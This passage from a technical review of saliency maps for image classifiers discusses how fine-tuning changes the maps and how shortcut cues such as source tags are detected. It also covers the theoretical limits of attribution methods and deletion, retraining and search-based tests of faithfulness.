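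Kibria and Lafond also masked patches in order of their scores and tracked the predicted probability. The probability fell faster for the caption-trained network when they removed the highest-scoring patches first, which they take as a sign that its maps are more faithful. But it also fell faster when they removed the lowest-scoring patches first, so the network may simply be more sensitive to missing patches. The gap in average probability between the two orders is a fairer measure, with a larger gap indicating more faithful maps. On the birds, the gap was slightly larger for the classification-trained network (0.60) than for the caption-trained one (0.57). On the pets, it was larger for the caption-trained network (0.45 versus 0.40).

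Saliency maps can also differ between networks trained without captions. In *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2024) trained small networks either on ordinary labels or to imitate the outputs of a larger network. The most accurate networks learned only by imitation, but training on ordinary labels produced maps that scored better on both localisation and faithfulness. A network's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which parts of an image its maps will highlight.

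### Following one network through fine-tuning

All these studies compare separate networks after training. Very few other studies follow a single network's maps before, during and after fine-tuning, and most of those rely on examples. *Learning on the Job* (2022) shows Grad-CAM maps for a robot that plugs in connectors, which concentrated on the connector and its socket after fine-tuning on a new connector. *Group-CAM* (2021) shows maps from a ResNet-50 after 5, 10, 15 and 20 epochs of fine-tuning and describes them as becoming less noisy and better focused. However, that network trained on images altered with the method's own maps, so the improvement may not occur in ordinary fine-tuning.

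Two older studies looked at internal activity in networks that predict where people will look in a picture. In *Deep saliency*, He and Pugeault (2018) visualised the units of a VGG-19 before and after fine-tuning and found that fine-tuning greatly changed the patterns the deeper units responded to. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) varied the number of fine-tuned layers. Fine-tuning made the last convolutional layer respond more selectively to the things people look at, and one of its feature maps became tuned to human heads. Fine-tuning more layers did not improve the predictions further. Both studies measured learned features directly, but feature maps alone do not show what a class score depends on.

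The most systematic measurements are of attention. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how widely attention spread, before and after fine-tuning, in vision transformers from CLIP, a system that learns to match images with captions. In all 84 runs, the later half of the network determined whether attention broadened or narrowed overall. Even with a high learning rate, the spread in the first four of the twelve blocks stayed within 1.8% of its pretrained value, while in the last block it fell by 18.5% on pet photographs.

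Whether fine-tuning narrowed or broadened attention in the later blocks depended on the task. In the 48 runs with ViT-B/32, attention narrowed in all eight configurations with pets and broadened in seven of eight with satellite images. The contrast was weaker in the other 36 runs, with ViT-B/16, where attention broadened in five of six configurations with satellite images and in three of six with pets. The paper's explanation is that a single animal determines the breed, whereas the texture of the whole image determines the type of land use. If so, a network can learn a task well and still end up with more diffuse maps, so a narrower focus after fine-tuning is not a general measure of how much it has learned.

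Comparing a frozen network with a fully fine-tuned one would show whether a change in the maps requires new features or only a new output layer. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) makes this comparison, though for a special form of training that uses boxes to guide where the network takes its evidence from. For one transformer, this training raised the score of its Grad-CAM maps from 0.280 to 0.585. With the layers below the output frozen, the score rose only to 0.343, an increase about a fifth as large. For a convolutional network, the frozen version did slightly worse than the version given ordinary training. Most of the improvement therefore came from changed features.

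By contrast, in the work described earlier, Gairola and colleagues greatly improved the LRP maps of a frozen network by training its output layer with a new loss. They saw similar effects across several pretraining methods, architectures and types of map. The two results are compatible because the box training was designed to reshape the features, while the new loss was designed to leave them unchanged. Neither result shows how much of any improvement from ordinary fine-tuning comes from the features and how much from the output layer.

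A suitable measure for tracking the maps already exists for text. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) follows a language model during fine-tuning by comparing its maps from successive epochs on the same set $P$ of examples:

$$D_t = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\Big(1-\rho\big(E_t(x),\,E_{t-1}(x)\big)\Big)$$

$E_t(x)$ is the map for example $x$ after epoch $t$, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. The formula would work just as well for pixels as for words. A high $D_t$ means that the scores are still moving between words. A low $D_t$ could mean that the network has settled, that the learning rate has become tiny, or that the map does not depend on the weights, as with an edge detector, whose $D_t$ would be zero throughout.

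The measure also needs a class score from the start of fine-tuning, when the new output layer is still random. Cedro and Chlebus's two-stage procedure would avoid this problem, because at the end of the first stage the network has a trained output layer on top of unchanged ImageNet features. Comparing maps from that point with maps from the end of the second stage would isolate what fine-tuning the features adds, but Cedro and Chlebus report maps only for the finished networks.

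## Whether highlighted regions are the ones the network uses

A comparison with an untrained network can show that training moved a map's focus onto an object, but the trained network may still rely on something else. High accuracy doesn't show that a network uses the highlighted regions either, since the pneumothorax networks described above classified X-rays well while their maps stayed near chance. To find out whether a network uses a region, researchers have to change the region and check whether the output changes.

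### A source tag on horse photographs

The best-known case of researchers using a map to reach the right answer comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. One was a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on PASCAL photographs. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises the local edge patterns in an image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two were about equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

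The network's LRP maps marked the horse and its rider, but in some photographs the Fisher vector model's maps marked the lower left corner, which contained a small source tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade of using the collection. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer detected a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car, the model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag had virtually no effect on the network.

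The researchers needed the edits because the map alone had more than one explanation. A tag has sharp edges and strong contrast, and several of the methods discussed above highlight such places whatever the model has learned. Even a faithful map could not show whether the model would have found the horse without the tag. The map did show the researchers where to look, which they would have been unlikely to guess. Most horse photographs have no tag, so removing it left an ordinary-looking picture, and the model's failure cannot be explained by the picture looking strange.

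Researchers call this kind of shortcut a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces. That discovery also depended on removing the suspected cue, since Hans could not answer when he couldn't see their faces.

The fine-tuned network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their borders. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to recognise them. The researchers missed this when they looked through maps for all 20 classes. They found it only after grouping each class's maps by similarity, which showed that some of the aeroplane maps concentrated on the borders. Changing the type of padding then strongly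 affected the network's output. A few maps that highlight the object are therefore weak evidence about a whole class, because the network may use the object in some photographs and a shortcut in others.

Lapuschkin and colleagues think that pretraining helped the network rely on horses, since ImageNet includes related classes such as zebra and sorrel (a reddish-brown horse). This is plausible, but they did not test it. The two models differed in almost every respect, including the edition of the PASCAL collection they were trained on. The right comparison would have been with a copy of the network trained from random weights.

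### Gradients on images with an uninformative block

In ordinary photographs, nobody knows beforehand which pixels a network will use. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) therefore introduces a set of constructed images, called BlockMNIST, for which this is known. Each image has two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which sets the label. The other contains a square with lines through it, which is the same for both labels. The digit is on top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. The trained networks reached 99.99% test accuracy, and setting every pixel in the block without the digit to zero changed almost none of their predictions.

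The gradient maps of an ordinary ResNet-18 and multilayer perceptron nevertheless marked both blocks, while those of adversarially trained copies marked only the digit. Adversarial training slightly changes each training image in the way that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed image. This makes the network less sensitive to small changes.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the ordinary networks' maps marked the uninformative block because other images had a digit in that position. They call this feature leakage. To test this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit was always on top. The gradient maps of ordinary networks then marked only the digit.

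They also proved a result for a simplified version of the task, in which each image has $d$ blocks. One of the first $d/2$ blocks contains the signal, a fixed pattern whose plus or minus sign sets the label, and everything else is weak noise. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin between the two labels whose gradient has exactly the same size on all of the first $d/2$ blocks and is zero on the rest. If training converges, it leads to a maximum-margin classifier.

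A small case shows why this can happen. Suppose an image is a list of ten numbers, all zero except for a +1 or −1 somewhere among the first five, and the label is the sign of that number. The function

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

gets every label right, and its gradient is 1 at all five positions wherever the signal is. When Shah and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on this task, the gradients were also equal at the five positions. Adversarial training made them single out the position with the signal.

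The gradient is correct here, because adding a small number at an empty position would change the score. But a reader of the map wants to know where the signal is in this image. Gradient times input would find it, since the other numbers are zero. This would work less well on BlockMNIST, where the uninformative block also has bright lines. The maps there depend on what the network learned, namely that digits can appear in either place, but they still mark a block that has almost no influence on the prediction. The regions a map highlights can therefore result from training without being the ones the network used for that image.

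### Cues that the researchers planted

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, using images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When given the backgrounds alone, the network labelled 97% of them as the animal they had been paired with, so it had learned to use the background.

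Adebayo and colleagues compared 15 kinds of saliency map with two target pictures. The first target marked the whole background and none of the animal. Thirteen methods had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.44 to 0.70 with it, while two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.1. The second target multiplied the first by the method's own map of the empty background, and all the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on it. They conclude that the maps reveal the background cue.

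The second comparison is weaker evidence than it appears from the scores. An edge detector gives nearly the same result for a bamboo forest whether or not a dog is standing in it, so its output should also match that target well. The comparison is informative only if the maps of a network that ignores the background would score lower.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, include such a control. They used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. In one class of each training set, they planted a text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They then measured how strongly a network relied on the cue:

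$$\text{score} = P\big(\text{prediction becomes } c \text{ when the cue is added}\;\big|\;\text{prediction was not } c\big)$$

Here $c$ is the class that had the cue in training. A network counted as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

The table shows the SSIM between the saliency maps of tagged images and a target image that marks only the tag. For each task, the first column is for a network that relied on the tag and the second is for a normal network.

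| Map | Bone age: relies on tag | Bone age: normal | Knee: relies on tag | Knee: normal | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

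Guided backpropagation matched the tag best when the network used it, but also gave the strongest false alarms on the hand, knee and dog images. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better for the normal network than for the one that relied on it. Seeing a suspected tag highlighted is therefore little evidence that the network uses it. Pasting the tag onto other images and counting how often the label changes, as the score above does, gives a much clearer answer and needs no map. With the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

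### Cues that nobody suspects

A developer who has never thought of the tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues imitated this situation by using untagged images to compare the maps of a normal network with those of a network that relied on the tag. For guided backpropagation, the SSIM was between 0.64 and 0.75, so the maps showed little sign of that reliance. For the other three methods it was 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb. They still conclude that these methods would not reveal an unknown cue. That may well be right, but the comparison needs a second normal network as a baseline, because Woerl and colleagues found differences between equally accurate networks.

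Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to the use of SSIM here. They constructed ideal maps, which marked a planted stripe exactly when they should, and maps of pure noise. The SSIM with the correct picture was 1.000 for the ideal maps and 0.965 for the noise, so a perfect method and a useless one would get nearly the same score.

As an alternative, they trained a classifier to tell from a single map whether the network behind it relied on a cue, much like the test suggested earlier for maps from trained and untrained networks. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30. On images of simple shapes, it was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise added to the whole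 image, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better, 84% to 90%, on images that belonged to the class with the planted cue but did not contain the cue.

The maps therefore did contain information about a cue that was missing from the image, although people often could not see it. This is a fair correction to the 2022 conclusion, but it doesn't give the developer a practical tool. Training the classifier took 140 networks whose reliance on that cue was already known, and anyone able to do this would already have suspected the cue.

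### People who judge networks from maps

In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with a network's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. With the gradient and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for a network that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Even with the first two methods, some people recommended the faulty network. Participants firmly rejected a network whose top layer had random weights, but mainly because its predictions were wrong.

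In the 2022 study, researchers warned only some of the 200 participants that the network might rely on an irrelevant cue. With SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 3 for a faulty one, with or without the warning. Without any explanation, both groups gave the faulty network a median rating of 4. The maps made people somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. The only group that rejected it, with a median rating of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept chosen by the user, such as "has a tag". TCAV works for a cue that someone has thought of in advance.

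A map can also do harm if nobody examines it closely. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without checking the explanation. These studies used planted cues and mostly amateur judges, so a radiologist who studies maps every day might do better. Chaszczewicz also warns that results from images with a known answer may not hold for real ones.

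### The same predictions with a different map

Better training for users would not remove every difficulty, because the class scores behind most maps are not fixed by the network's predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show this in a few lines. Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to the score of every class. The softmax then gives

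$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{S_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{S_j(x)}} = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)}}$$

The factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every image. But the gradient map changes from $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$ to $\partial S_c/\partial x_i + \partial g/\partial x_i$. If $g$ is a large multiple of the brightness of the top left pixel, the map will peak at that pixel for every class and every photograph. Gairola and colleagues' two output layers differed in a similar way, and gave identical predictions but very different LRP maps.

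One can avoid the problem by differentiating the logarithm of the probability instead:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_j p_j\,\frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so the contribution of $g$ cancels out of the difference. The drawback is that the difference mixes classes, which is why most methods use class scores.

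Nobody adds such a function on purpose, and the gradient maps of ordinary networks are far from arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest a reason. They treat $e^{S_c(x)}$ as a measure, up to a constant factor, of how common an image $x$ is among images of class $c$, so the gradient of the score points towards images that are more typical of the class. If training happens to make this measure roughly realistic, the gradients will follow the structure of real images. To test this, they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an added term that pushed the measure towards the real distribution. The gradient maps became more structured and did better on tests of explanations, although accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Pushing the measure away from the real distribution made the maps worse.

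On this view, a gradient map for "dog" may partly show what makes a picture look like a typical photograph of a dog. Some of those features may play no part in the choice between "dog" and "cat". The experiment supports the link between a realistic measure and orderly maps, but it is still a conjecture that ordinary training produces such a measure by accident.

### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) is about what a person can infer from a map about how the network would respond to a different input. Its main theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness (the adding-up rule from earlier) and linearity. Linearity requires that when a model's output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have had on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

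An example with one input shows what can go wrong. Compare these two functions, with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad h(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.75)$$

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. If the input rises to 1.1, $f$ rises to 1.1 but $h$ falls to 0.8, and the user cannot tell from the score which will happen. In a model that adds up separate functions of each pixel, linearity gives every pixel's score the same ambiguity. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because a function can have the same value at the baseline and the actual input but change sharply near either of them.

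The theorem assumes that the possible models form a mildly rich class, which roughly means that they can bend in such ways. Two ReLU units are enough for this example, as $h$ shows. Under that assumption, the scores do not guarantee that a user will do better than random guessing at predicting the network's response or deciding whether it relies on a spurious feature. Even for very simple models outside this class, the methods lead to wrong answers with significant probability.

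The impossibility result rules out a general guarantee, but the networks people train in practice may behave much better than the worst members of the class. Strong assumptions about the training procedure or the data could restore a guarantee. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. The plain gradient shows how a network responds to very small changes, but not how it responds to the removal of a whole region. The theorem also concerns only inference from the scores. Running the two functions at 1.1 shows the difference immediately, and Lapuschkin and colleagues ran a similar test when they gave their model edited photographs.

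### Deletion tests and their difficulties

Deletion tests replace the highest-scoring pixels or regions first, often with a neutral fill such as grey, and measure how quickly the output falls. An insertion test starts from the neutral image and restores the highest-scoring regions first. Occlusion maps, like those of Zeiler and Fergus, use the same kind of edit to create the map itself.

The result of a deletion test depends on which output is measured. Suppose a network scores "dog" at 8 and "cat" at 2, and after a deletion the scores are 5 and −1. The "dog" score has fallen by 3, but the probability of "dog" is still 99.8%. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy.

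Many evaluations still use class scores. In one comparison in *Playing the Network Backward*, the class score over the first fifth of the deletions averaged 5.91 for the gradient, 5.83 for integrated gradients, 5.29 for DeepLIFT and 5.17 for SmoothGrad. The peak of the map fell on the object in 56%, 64%, 73% and 79% of cases, respectively. The methods that located objects better also lowered the score more, as one would expect if the network uses the objects. But both measures may favour smooth maps. In the deletion test, this could be because removing a connected patch removes a whole part of the object, while removing the same number of scattered pixels leaves neighbours that look much the same.

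The most common objection to deletion tests, raised by Sundararajan and colleagues in 2017, is that the output may fall only because a photograph with a hole in it is unfamiliar. The output may also stay high even when the saliency map is correct. Akhavan Rahnama describes a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, in which LIME correctly marks the bird's body. With the body deleted, a ResNet still predicts a kind of bird, and the test counts this against LIME. The network may be wrong about a kind of image it was never trained to handle, or the hole itself may have the shape of a bird.

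One alternative is to fill the removed region with a blurred copy of itself, as Binder and colleagues did in the test where guided backpropagation beat the gradient. Blurring avoids the hard borders of a grey patch, but it leaves colours and rough shapes in place. Blur is also not always neutral, since the networks in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues learned to use a blurred background as evidence for a class.

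The other main reply is to train a new network on the altered images, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Researchers call this remove and retrain, or ROAR. Shah and colleagues applied it in both directions. For each image, they kept only the share $k$ of pixels with the largest gradients, set the others to zero, trained a new network on the results and measured its accuracy. They then did the same with the pixels that had the smallest gradients, and took the difference:

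$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{largest } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{smallest } k)$$

The difference averages zero for a random ranking. For ordinary multilayer perceptrons, it was positive on photographs of house numbers but close to zero on Fashion MNIST. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new network than those with the largest. For adversarially trained networks it was positive, in line with the BlockMNIST results. Results without retraining were broadly similar but less consistent, so unfamiliar images were probably not the main cause.

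A retrained network may use the remaining pixels in a way the original network never did. In Birchfield's example, where every car had a white square in the corner, a new network trained without the squares would learn to recognise the cars themselves. Its accuracy could stay high even though the original network depended on the square. If the map marked the square only on cars, blacking it out would leave a black square on every car, which the new network could use just as easily. More generally, the pattern of deleted pixels can itself reveal the class. Akhavan Rahnama adds that the result can depend on how the deleted pixels are filled in and on new relationships among them, so the comparison is no longer a controlled experiment.

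A simpler safeguard is to delete regions of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image. If deleting the marked region lowers the output much more, the strangeness of the altered image alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Researchers should run the same test on an edge detector and on a map that always marks the centre, because a saliency map that does no better than these has not been shown to add any information about the network. When researchers suspect a specific cue, a realistic edit is better still. Shah and colleagues' blacked-out block is convincing because the predictions hardly changed even though the altered images were unusual, so there is no fall in accuracy for the strangeness to explain.

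### Finding the evidence by searching

Some recent methods build the map from interventions and do without gradients. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, argue that a plausible heatmap is not enough, and that one must test faithfulness by changing the image. They divide the image into small regions and look for a set $S$ of exactly $k$ regions that supports the prediction. Two quantities describe such a set:

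$$\text{Suff}(S) = f(x_S), \qquad \text{Necc}(S) = 1 - f(x_{U\setminus S})$$

Here $U$ is the set of all regions, $x_S$ is the image with everything outside $S$ replaced by a baseline, and $f$ is the probability of the chosen answer. Sufficiency is high if the regions in $S$ alone produce the answer, and necessity is high if the network no longer gives that answer without them.

Deletion and insertion tests can disagree. Suppose a network recognises a dog whenever the image shows at least one ear. Either ear is then sufficient, but neither is necessary. A deletion test that removes one region at a time would give each ear a score of zero, because the other remains. If recognition instead requires both ears, an insertion test that adds one region at a time would give each ear a score of zero. In each case, the test has to remove or add both ears together to show that they matter.

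Ten regions out of 64 can be chosen in about 151 billion ways, far too many to try them all. Gu and colleagues' method, TRACE, therefore samples sets at random, runs the network on each and keeps the best. It then samples more often from the regions that appeared in the best sets, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. In their main experiments, they search only for sufficiency.

They also applied TRACE to two models that answer questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B. These models sometimes answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no". They used TRACE to look for the regions behind these wrong answers, and a single mask based on those regions corrected 94.4% of the errors for Qwen and 96.0% for LLaVA. This is direct evidence that the masks affected the answers.

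It is less certain that the regions contain what the model mistook for the object. A search that tries many masks and keeps the best may find one that works only because of how the model happens to handle masked images. Testing random masks of the same size, and moving the chosen mask elsewhere in the image, would help rule this out. The search also maximises the sufficiency score, so a high score is partly a result of the search itself.

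Even a perfectly faithful mask would not show that the network had learned anything. An untrained network's output also depends on some regions more than others, and the same search would find those regions. Gu and colleagues tested only trained models, so their results don't include a comparison with an untrained copy.
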